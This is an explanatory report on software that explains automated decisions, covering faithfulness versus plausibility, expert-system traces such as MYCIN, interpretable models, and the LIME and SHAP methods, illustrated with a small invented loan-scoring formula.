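# Software that explains automated decisions: how it works, how faithful it is, and what it can contribute to accountability

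## What does explanation software do, and what is it meant to achieve?

Explanation software gives people an account of how a computer system reached a decision. Organisations increasingly use it when they refuse loans, suspend drivers or rank job applicants by computer, and computer scientists study it as explainable artificial intelligence. It explains automated decisions, meaning decisions about people that a computer system makes or largely determines, even if an employee signs them off.

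Suppose a lender turns down an applicant, who asks why. Depending on the lender's software, the answer could be a list of the rules the application triggered: income below a limit, a postcode on a watch list, 20 points added for the combination, and a total that was too high. It could be a list of factors ranked by importance, such as income, then postcode, then time in the current job. Or it could be a paragraph from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it, politely explaining that a short employment history leaves some doubt about repayment.

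The applicant cannot tell from the wording which of these describes the calculation behind the refusal. The rule list may be a printout of the calculation itself. The ranking usually comes from a separate program that tests the scoring system from outside. The paragraph may be based on the score, on the ranking, or on little more than the usual wording of refusal letters. Some banks already use different systems for scoring and writing. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes predictive models that score and rate corporate borrowers, and generative systems that draft the narrative for the credit file, sometimes on a single vendor's platform. So the software that writes up the decision may have had no part in calculating the score.

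"Ethical IT" is a loose label for explanation software, which is meant to make computer decisions answerable. The label does not define a technical category, and Spiekermann's *Ethical IT innovation* uses it instead for an approach to designing systems around human values from the start. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) counts transparency and accountability among the "hygiene factors" of engineering, which avoid harm but do not make a system ethical in the sense of serving a good purpose. For example, a lender could explain every refusal accurately and still treat its applicants unfairly.

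### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Real credit models are mostly too large for anyone to work through on paper, so an invented one serves as the worked example throughout. It has three yes/no inputs, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: low income (I), short job tenure (T), and flagged postcode (P), which means an address in an area that the lender treats as risky. The lender computes

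Risk = 20 + 10I + 5T + 20(I × P)

and refuses at 50 or more. An applicant with all three scores 20 + 10 + 5 + 20 = 55, and the lender refuses. With only three inputs, every possible applicant fits into a small table.

| Applicant's income and postcode | Score without short tenure | Score with short tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor flagged postcode | 20 | 25 |
| Flagged postcode only | 20 | 25 |
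| Low income only | 30 | 35 |
| Low income and flagged postcode | 50 (refusal) | 55 (refusal) |

Most of the difficulty in explaining this model comes from its last term. The product I × P equals 1 only when both inputs do, so the postcode flag adds 20 points to a low-paid applicant's score and nothing to a better-paid applicant's. Postcode therefore has no single effect on the score, and the 20 points are due to income as much as to postcode, because removing either input removes them all.

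Job tenure adds five points to the score of everyone who has it. It never changes a decision, because the lender refuses all applicants who have both a low income and a flagged postcode, and no one else. An input can therefore raise a score without changing the outcome, and an explanation that mentions that input may be describing either the score or the refusal.

### Records, reports from outside, and how much they cover

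In this field, a model is a function that turns the facts of a case into a score or a decision. A computer usually learns it from data, but people can also write one by hand, as with the loan formula. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A clerk with the loan formula could check any refusal in under a minute, but the same formula is a black box to an applicant who never sees it. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes American judges who relied on a sentencing tool without understanding its criteria, partly because the method was proprietary.

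A trace is a record, made while the system runs, of the rules or steps that produced the decision. For the applicant who scores 55, it would read: start at 20; low income, add 10; short tenure, add 5; low income with flagged postcode, add 20; total 55, which is at least 50; refuse. The rule list in the opening example is a trace if the scoring program wrote it while scoring, but not if somebody drew it up afterwards to look like the program's rules.

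A post-hoc explanation is produced after a decision, by a separate procedure from the one that made it. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out that such procedures often need no knowledge of a model's inner workings, as long as they can submit cases and read the results. A tester with that kind of access to the loan model could resubmit the refused application without the postcode flag, see the score fall from 55 to 35, and report that the lender would have approved the loan without the flag. That is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. The ranked list of factors usually comes from a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output.

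The term "post hoc" describes when and how an explanation was produced, not whether it is true. The tester's report is correct, although the tester never saw the formula. But the same experiment on a better-paid applicant would show no change, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores postcodes.

That conclusion rests on a confusion between one case and the whole model. Phillips and colleagues use the terms local and global. A local explanation covers a single decision, or a small set of them: "your low income and your postcode together took you over the limit." A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general: "a flagged postcode raises the risk score, but only for people on low incomes." If people can read the model directly, the same text provides both, because anyone can put one applicant's facts through the published formula. A black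 box needs separate local and global explanations, and a true statement of one kind can mislead a reader who wanted the other. For example, "short tenure raises the risk score" is a true global statement about the loan model, but an applicant who mistook it for the reason for a refusal, and waited a year before reapplying, would have wasted the year.

### Faithful accounts and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, as the following three letters about the loan model's 55-point refusal show.

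- The lender refused because low income combined with a flagged postcode took the score over the limit.
- The lender refused because of low income.
- The lender refused because of a short employment history.

The letter that names the combination is faithful, because the lender would approve the application if either half were absent. The letter about low income alone is accurate, since the refusal did depend on income, but it leaves out the postcode, which the applicant would probably most want to challenge. The letter about employment history mentions a factor that the model did count, but it gives the wrong reason for the refusal, because removing the five points for tenure still leaves a score of 50 and a refusal. It may well be the most persuasive letter, because people expect lenders to care about steady work and may find it odd that an address matters.

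That letter is a rationalisation, a plausible account that gives reasons other than those that produced the decision, even if nobody intended to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common design in which a separate text generator learns to explain a model's outputs by imitating explanations that people have written. The training rewards text that resembles a good human explanation but does not check it against the model's computation, so the explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful.

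The letter about income shows why Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so nearly all explanations would fail a strict yes-or-no test. They instead ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, with a given model or range of cases. This seems right, but someone still has to decide what "enough" means. An explanation that omits the postcode might do for a customer-service summary but would be useless to an investigator looking for discrimination by neighbourhood.

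People are not reliable at explaining their own decisions either. Phillips and colleagues review psychological experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants fail to recall accurately what they chose and then give reasons for selections they never made. Other work in their review suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards. A human loan officer's sincere explanation may therefore also be a rationalisation, so replacing the software with a person would not guarantee a faithful explanation. This hardly excuses the software, because a lender can rerun a stored model on the same application with one input changed, which is impossible with a loan officer's past decision.

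A convincing but unfaithful explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but false, they argue, this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. An applicant who gets no explanation at least knows that something is missing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, which makes pursuing it an ethical issue. A lender, for example, benefits when an applicant accepts a refusal letter without argument.

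In this report, faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches what the model did. Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since an explanation can accurately describe a bad decision or misdescribe a good one. In work on language models, "faithful" often has another meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the model's own decision process from faithfulness to the input text, which a summary has if it adds nothing to the document it summarises. A language model could write a refusal letter that matches every fact in the applicant's file and still give the wrong reason for the refusal. Faithfulness to the decision process is hard to measure when nobody can observe that process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied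 Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring it an open problem for language models.

### What the account is for

The purpose of an explanation depends on who uses it. According to the survey by Phillips and colleagues, developers use explanations to find faults in a model or its training data, regulators use them to check whether a system meets a legal requirement, and people affected by a decision use them to change their behaviour or to appeal. Guidance from the British data protection regulator, the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), gives a broader aim of enabling people affected by a decision made with AI to hold someone accountable for it.

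Accountability is a vague word in ordinary use. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that it has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and offers a narrow definition that people can check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars dispute whether possible consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because without them the actor is merely supplying information. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress.

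In the loan case the actor is the lender, and the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. The model is neither actor nor forum. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide that reads "a computer can never be held accountable". Lechterman reports a contrary view from Floridi and Sanders, that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But being modified or deleted would not make a credit model accountable under Bovens's narrower definition, because it is the lender that chose to use the model who owes the explanation.

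Explanation software could supply one part of this relation, the material the actor uses to explain its conduct. An ombudsman with a faithful account of the 55-point refusal would know that the loan would have been approved without the postcode flag, and could start by asking about the flag. The letter about employment history would lead the ombudsman to spend time on the wrong question. Faithfulness therefore matters to accountability, even for readers who aren't interested in how models work.

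But Bovens's actor must also justify its conduct, which means arguing that a decision was right or lawful, not just describing what caused it. The trace of the loan decision records that 20 points were added for a low income in a flagged postcode, but it contains no argument that a lender may take into account where poor people live. In Lechterman's version of the definition, one party accounts to another for something according to a standard. The trace does not include that standard, which for the use of postcodes comes from law or morals, outside the model. The questioning, judgement and consequences must come from a forum with the power to impose them. Even a lender that published its whole formula on its website would, in Bovens's terms, have achieved transparency but not yet accountability, because publication does not oblige any particular body to examine the formula.

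## When is the explanation a record of the decision itself?

The surest way to get a faithful account of a program's decision is to have the program record each step as it runs. Programmers were building such software in the 1970s, when much of applied artificial intelligence consisted of expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics.

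### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism in a patient's blood. It looks up the rules that could settle the goal and checks their conditions, some through further rules and some by asking the doctor. As it works, it builds a record called a "history tree", which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry holds a goal, the rules MYCIN tried, and the reason for any rule's failure.

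In one of their examples, MYCIN has reached question 15, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, which comes to this:

- Already known: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen.
- Still needed: the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
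- Conclusion: strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

A second WHY moves up the tree, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism, while HOW moves down it. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites rule 27 and the degree of certainty the rule supplied. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

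MYCIN's explanations are a trace, because the program translates the same rules it runs into English. Its programmers wrote the rules from a library of 60 components and gave each component an English template, so the program can turn any rule into a sentence. The usual alternative was "canned text", messages that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the program. Swartout points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers can change the code without changing the message, so the two may no longer agree.

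### What the trace leaves out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes the limits he found when he tried to teach medical students with these traces. One of his examples is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug builds up in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. MYCIN contains neither fact, so a student who asks for the reason gets only the rule back. Clancey also found that the doctors often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

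Other parts of the trace, though faithful, can mislead a reader who takes them for medical reasoning. MYCIN might raise alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had typed in the alcoholism rule first. According to Clancey, the certainty figure in a rule about causes combines the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it is to consider the disease when choosing a treatment, so a figure such as 0.4 should not be read as a probability.

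Swartout met the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. The program's trace for a patient with a thyroid disorder includes setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, among several record-keeping steps, but not the reason the disorder calls for a smaller dose. The programmers needed that knowledge to write the program, but the program runs without it.

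Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN (Swartout, 1983), starts with two stores of knowledge. One holds facts about causes, such as that low potassium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way. The other holds general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN matches the principle to the facts, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and writes a check for each into the dosing program. If a doctor later asks why that program requests a potassium level, XPLAIN looks up this derivation and prints the causal argument for a lower dose.

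XPLAIN therefore gives the actual grounds for a rule, but those grounds are only as good as the facts that people put into the system. In the loan example, such a system might trace the 20 points for a low income in a flagged postcode to a stored claim that low-paid people in those areas miss more payments. An ombudsman could test that claim against the lender's data, whereas the instruction "add 20" alone contains no claim to test.

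Swartout's method also suits rules that somebody reasoned out. If a computer had learned the loan formula from past repayments, the answer to "why 20 points?" might just be that 20 fitted the data best.

### Models short enough to read

Many learned models are nonetheless small enough for people to read. They come in a few familiar forms, and the loan model fits into all of them. A scorecard is a list of points to add up:

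| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every application | 20 |
| Low income | 10 |
| Short job tenure | 5 |
| Low income and flagged postcode together | 20 |
| **Refuse at** | **50 or more** |

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the computer checks in order. The loan model needs only one: if the applicant has a low income and a flagged postcode, refuse; otherwise approve. A decision tree expresses the same rule as questions. The first is whether the applicant has a low income. If so, the second is whether the postcode is flagged. Two yeses lead to refusal, and every other path leads to approval.

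The rule list and the tree give the same decision as the scorecard for all eight possible applicants. But they leave out tenure and the score, so neither is a trace if the lender uses the scorecard to decide. A summary written from outside the system can also become wrong when the system changes. If the lender lowered its limit to 35, the scorecard would refuse a low-paid applicant with short tenure and no postcode flag, but the old rule list would still approve them.

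Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for using readable models wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. Explanation software usually fits a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. She argues that a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a person reading an explanation cannot tell whether their case is one of those. Even when the imitation produces the same output as the black box, it can rely on different inputs.

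Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so ProPublica's model could have given weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. The formula is secret, so outsiders could not check. Her argument doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because a formula can treat Black defendants unfairly without having race as an input.

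COMPAS has other faults that a short model would avoid. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information, which people type in by hand. If each item had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one mistake.

She contrasts this with a rule list that a learning program called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS.

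CORELS finds such lists by making the following quantity as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ sets how much an extra rule must reduce errors to be included. At λ = 0.01, a rule must remove at least one error per hundred cases. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found it for the Broward data in under a minute.

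COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin, because she acknowledges that human experts designed it and that its documentation suggests people could read the formula if the company published it. The obstacle in this case is secrecy, and a vendor has little reason to replace a product it sells with three free rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable models are.

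Rudin's argument against explanations works best against imitation models. It is less convincing against a limited claim that someone has checked on the real system. For example, the tester's counterfactual about the postcode flag is true, although it covers very little of the model. Rudin also objects that counterfactuals do not help people combine a score with information outside the database, such as an unusually serious charge.

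Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat the case against imitation models and partly build the conclusion into their definitions. They define an explanation model as one that is unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown because, they argue, a fully faithful one would turn the original into a readable model. Under that definition, testing could never show an explanation of a black box to be faithful.

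### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and readability. She limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as income or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review that she co-wrote, repeats that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data.

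Newer results are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. The gap between the best black box and the better of two simple models was below 0.05 on five of the seven. On one dataset the best black box scored 0.716 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.701, a difference too small for most lenders to defend secrecy. On another the best black box scored 0.638 and the better simple model scored 0.448.

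The comparison used ordinary decision trees and logistic regression, so it did not test the optimised models that Rudin recommends. XNNTab is a neural network whose designers try to give its internal features readable meanings. It came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets, but its designers ran the comparison, and an applicant might find the network harder to check than a scorecard.

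Evidence from other fields also suggests that the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of 16 pharmaceutical prediction tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but only to a limited extent. A second study in the same review, on public policy, found no direct trade-off and found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

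A lender that wanted a readable model would probably have to try several. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Two methods usually did best at predicting quantities. For yes/no classification, such as deciding whether to refuse a loan, they found no stable ranking and could not reliably predict from a dataset's features which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so it cannot settle the main dispute, but it shows that a poor result from one simple model is weak evidence that a black box is necessary.

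These results support Rudin's claim that readable models are not necessarily less accurate, but not the stronger claim that they never are. On tabular data they often lose little accuracy and sometimes lose a great deal. Her milder proposal therefore looks the better of the two, because it would produce a comparison for each use without the answer being assumed in advance. Readable models can also have faults other than inaccuracy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, used a simple rule that turned out to be unlawful.

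### Letting a formal procedure decide

A scorecard needs structured inputs, but much of what organisations know about people is in letters, notes and scanned documents. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues against Rudin that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. To address this, some recent designs use a language model to turn the text into facts and a formal procedure to make the decision from those facts.

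*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, which applies this to clinical trials, where doctors have to check patients against long lists of entry requirements. A language model first rewrites the requirements as logical conditions and searches the patient's record for the matching facts. VERDICT labels each fact as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy for missing information, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then tests the facts against the requirements. If they are compatible, the patient is eligible. VERDICT also finds a smallest set of facts that would reverse the decision if changed, and a language model writes up the result for the clinician.

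The same calculation produces both the decision and its explanation, as in MYCIN. The explanation can still be incomplete, because the designers define the last calculation to return only one smallest set of facts. For the 55-point loan refusal, that set might include low income and leave out the postcode.

The designers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the whole decision. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, with GPT-4.1, VERDICT reached an F1 of 0.900 and the next-best system reached 0.884. On another 363 pairs, with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. So the formal step did not reduce accuracy here, although the first margin is small. A clinician also compared the systems' written reasons without knowing their source, and preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one of the other systems, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against another, with two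 ties.

The larger differences were in consistency. The designers gave the rival systems an explicit policy for missing information and applied it to each condition for them, but the systems' final decisions followed the policy in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases. The designers also edited patient records to remove the reasons these systems had given for rejection. The best rival system then changed its decision in 65 per cent of the valid cases, and the worst in 27 per cent.

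VERDICT reports 100 per cent on this last test, but that figure comes from a theorem about the solver and the facts in its formal representation. It does not measure how often the whole system would change its answer when given an edited patient record.

### When a language model supplies the facts

Suppose a lender uses a language model to fill in the loan formula's three inputs from an applicant's documents. The applicant earns a good salary, has a short job tenure and lives in a flagged postcode, so the correct score is 25. The language model mistakes a fortnightly payslip for a monthly one and records a low income, which raises the score to 55, and the lender refuses the loan. The trace accurately records the calculation, including 10 points for low income and 20 for the combination, but it is wrong about the applicant's income and doesn't show how the model derived that income from the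 payslip.

MYCIN had the same boundary, where it printed "You said so", but a doctor had supplied the fact and could usually say where it came from. If a language model supplies the facts instead, the readable part of the system takes its input from a black box.

The VERDICT paper measures part of this problem. It traces all 59 cases in which the system disagreed with the official answers on the set of 363. In 31 of them, the official answers seemed to be based on a different assumption about missing information, and in 10 the language model had misread the text. That is a misreading rate of 2.8 per cent, but it counts only misreadings that came with a wrong decision. A misread fact can also make the reasons wrong while the decision stays correct. In a separate check, 94.3 per cent of the translated criteria were fully correct. The patient records were synthetic, and real ones are messier.

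VERDICT links each condition to its source text and labels anything the record did not contain as an assumption, so a reader can check these, correct one fact and run the solver again. The written summary also needs checking, because a language model produces it and could misstate a sound derivation.

Leonelli treats the step from language to formal variables as the main unsolved problem in his own proposal, the Glassbox Framework. In his example, eligibility for welfare benefits, experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with the probabilities that connect them. The network would make the inference from facts that a language model extracts. If those facts conflict, the network sends the language model back to the documents. This should catch a file that records someone as both unemployed and in full-time work. It would be less useful against the misread payslip, because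 a low income is compatible with a short job tenure and a flagged postcode.

### Logs that record without interpreting

Finding that mistake afterwards depends on what the lender stored. A decision log is a dated record of what went into a system and what came out. For the loan, it might hold the original documents, the extracted facts, the version of the formula, the score and any changes an employee made. An investigator could then open the payslip, see that it covers two weeks, correct the income and rerun the formula. A log that held only "score 55, refused" would be accurate but would give the investigator almost no help in finding the mistake.

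Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed something similar for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Their "black box" is a recorder like the one in an aircraft, not an opaque model. It would continuously store what a robot's sensors detect and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. It would not identify the cause or who was at fault. This is a strength, because a device that only stores events is not built to produce a convincing explanation, although its designers still choose which events it stores.

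Logs also show patterns that no single trace can. Each refusal under the loan model looks like the result of one applicant's points, but a year's log would show that every refused applicant lived in a flagged postcode. Someone has to look for that pattern and be able to understand the entries. With a scorecard, this takes an afternoon. A neural network can log every number it computes on the way to a score. That log would be a complete trace of the decision, but hardly anyone could use it to explain why the lender refused.

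## How do tools explain a model that nobody can read?

A neural network that scores loan applications may contain thousands of numerical weights, and an applicant could not learn from them why the lender refused. But a tester can resubmit an application with one answer changed, and the best-known explanation tools build on such trials. LIME fits a simple formula to the scores of applications similar to the one being explained. SHAP divides the difference between the application's score and a baseline score among the inputs. A counterfactual search looks for a small change to the application that would reverse the decision.

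The loan model can stand in for the network, as long as the tools have access only to its scores and not to its formula. The applicant has a low income, a short job tenure and a flagged postcode. Changing one of these at a time gives four results:

| Application submitted | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As received | 55 | Refuse |
| Without the low income | 25 | Approve |
| Without the short tenure | 50 | Refuse |
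| Without the flagged postcode | 35 | Approve |

### LIME: a simple formula for similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats any model as a black box and explains one case at a time, in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its features switched off. In a text this means deleting words, and in a photograph it means greying out patches.
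2. Run the model on every copy and record the results.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, so that errors on close copies cost the most.

The formula is a surrogate model, and its slopes are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

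Here f is the black box, the sum runs over the altered copies z, and π(z) is the weight of a copy. Ribeiro and colleagues set that weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how slowly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates, and in their experiments it caps the number of features the explanation may mention at K. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

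For the loan, suppose LIME uses only the four applications in the table. Removing the low income lowers the score by 30, removing the short tenure lowers it by 5, and removing the flagged postcode lowers it by 20. Those three slopes already add up to 55, so the constant is zero:

Surrogate risk = 30I + 5T + 20P

This formula is exact for all four applications, but for an applicant with none of the three features it predicts 0, when the true score is 20. Removing either half of the 20-point combination takes away all 20 points, so both slopes include them, and the formula subtracts them twice for an applicant with neither half.

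The weights made no difference there because a formula with four unknowns can fit any four such results exactly. They matter once LIME uses all eight possible applications, because no weighted sum can fit all eight results exactly.

| How the copies are weighted | Constant | Income | Tenure | Postcode | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equally | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
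| Weight halves with each changed input | 11.1 | 23.3 | 5 | 13.3 | 52.8 |
| Almost all weight on the closest copies | near 0 | near 30 | 5 | near 20 | near 55 |

So low income can count for 20 points or 30, depending on a setting the applicant never sees. The equally weighted surrogate is also wrong by five points for all eight possible applicants. If K, the cap on features, were set to 2, the explanation would leave out tenure, which is harmless here. If K were set to 1, it would mention only income, like the refusal letter that left out the postcode.

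Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any weighted sum to describe it, even close to one case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. A lender that did this would at least reveal when an explanation fit poorly.

A rough surrogate can still be useful to a developer. "'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" describes a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back for testing. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. The prediction for one message depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

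### SHAP: sharing out the difference between two scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among the players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between the person's score and a reference score. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the reference is usually the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline case. In the loan example, the reference could be an applicant with none of the three features, who scores 20. The tool would then divide the 35-point difference between the two applicants' scores among the three features.

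Shapley's method starts from the reference applicant, switches on the refused applicant's features one by one, and notes how much each adds. Because these amounts depend on the order, the method averages them over every order. For example, if postcode comes before income, postcode adds nothing and income adds 30, whereas if income comes first, income adds 10 and postcode adds 20.

| Order of switching on | Income adds | Tenure adds | Postcode adds |
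|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tenure, postcode | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Income, postcode, tenure | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Tenure, income, postcode | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Tenure, postcode, income | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Postcode, income, tenure | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Postcode, tenure, income | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **5** | **10** |

The general formula for the value of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

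The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score with only the inputs in S switched on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For income, the formula gives 10 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/6 + 30 × 1/6 + 30 × 1/3 = 20, as in the table.

The trace of the same decision records 10 points for low income, 5 for short tenure and 20 for the combination of income and postcode. SHAP has no entry for a combination, so it gives half of those 20 points to income and half to postcode. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), at the American bank Wells Fargo, reach the same split without game theory in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They measure the effect of one input twice, first with the other input at the refused applicant's value and then with it at the reference value,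 and take the average. For income, the two effects are 30 and 10 points, so the average is 20.

An equal split discards information that nobody can recover from the three values. A model with the formula 20 + 20I + 5T + 10P would produce identical SHAP values for this applicant, but it would add 10 points to the score of every applicant with a flagged postcode. An ombudsman with only the SHAP values could not tell whether better-paid applicants also get a higher risk score because of where they live.

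A reader also cannot treat a SHAP value as the effect of removing an input. Subtracting the postcode flag's 10 points gives a score of 45, but the model's actual score without the flag is 35. If the lender refused applicants who scored 40 or more, the subtraction would wrongly imply that this applicant would have been refused even without the flag.

The SHAP values also depend on which output the tool explains. If the tool counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the values are one half each for income and postcode and zero for tenure, which never changes a decision.

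Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per input, they show that only Shapley's formula has three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the values and the reference score add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its value does not fall.

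LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy. For example, the surrogate gave the applicant 50 instead of 55. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) counts this against LIME and in SHAP's favour. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after somebody has chosen v(S), the score to use when some inputs are missing.

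### What it means to remove an input

Most models cannot accept an application with a blank where the income should be. To calculate v(S), the tool has to put something in the blank, and the possible choices give different answers. Suppose it removes the applicant's income but keeps the short tenure and the flagged postcode:

- It can fill in the reference applicant's income, which is not low. The score is 25. This version is called baseline Shapley, and Nair and colleagues use it.
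- It can average over the incomes of all applicants. If half of them have low incomes, the result is halfway between 25 and 55, or 40.
- It can average over the incomes of people who also have short tenure and a flagged postcode. If 80 per cent of them have low incomes, the result is 49.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the average over similar people, which gives 49. But that calculation requires knowing how all the inputs vary together. Cickovic and Serafino's *Explainability in machine learning* describes this as very difficult to scale up. Practical versions therefore often assume that the inputs are unrelated and average over everybody. When inputs are related, the tool may test the model on applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history. Nair and colleagues warn that a model can be unreliable in such cases, because its training data included nothing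 like them. They recommend changing strongly related inputs together, as a single input.

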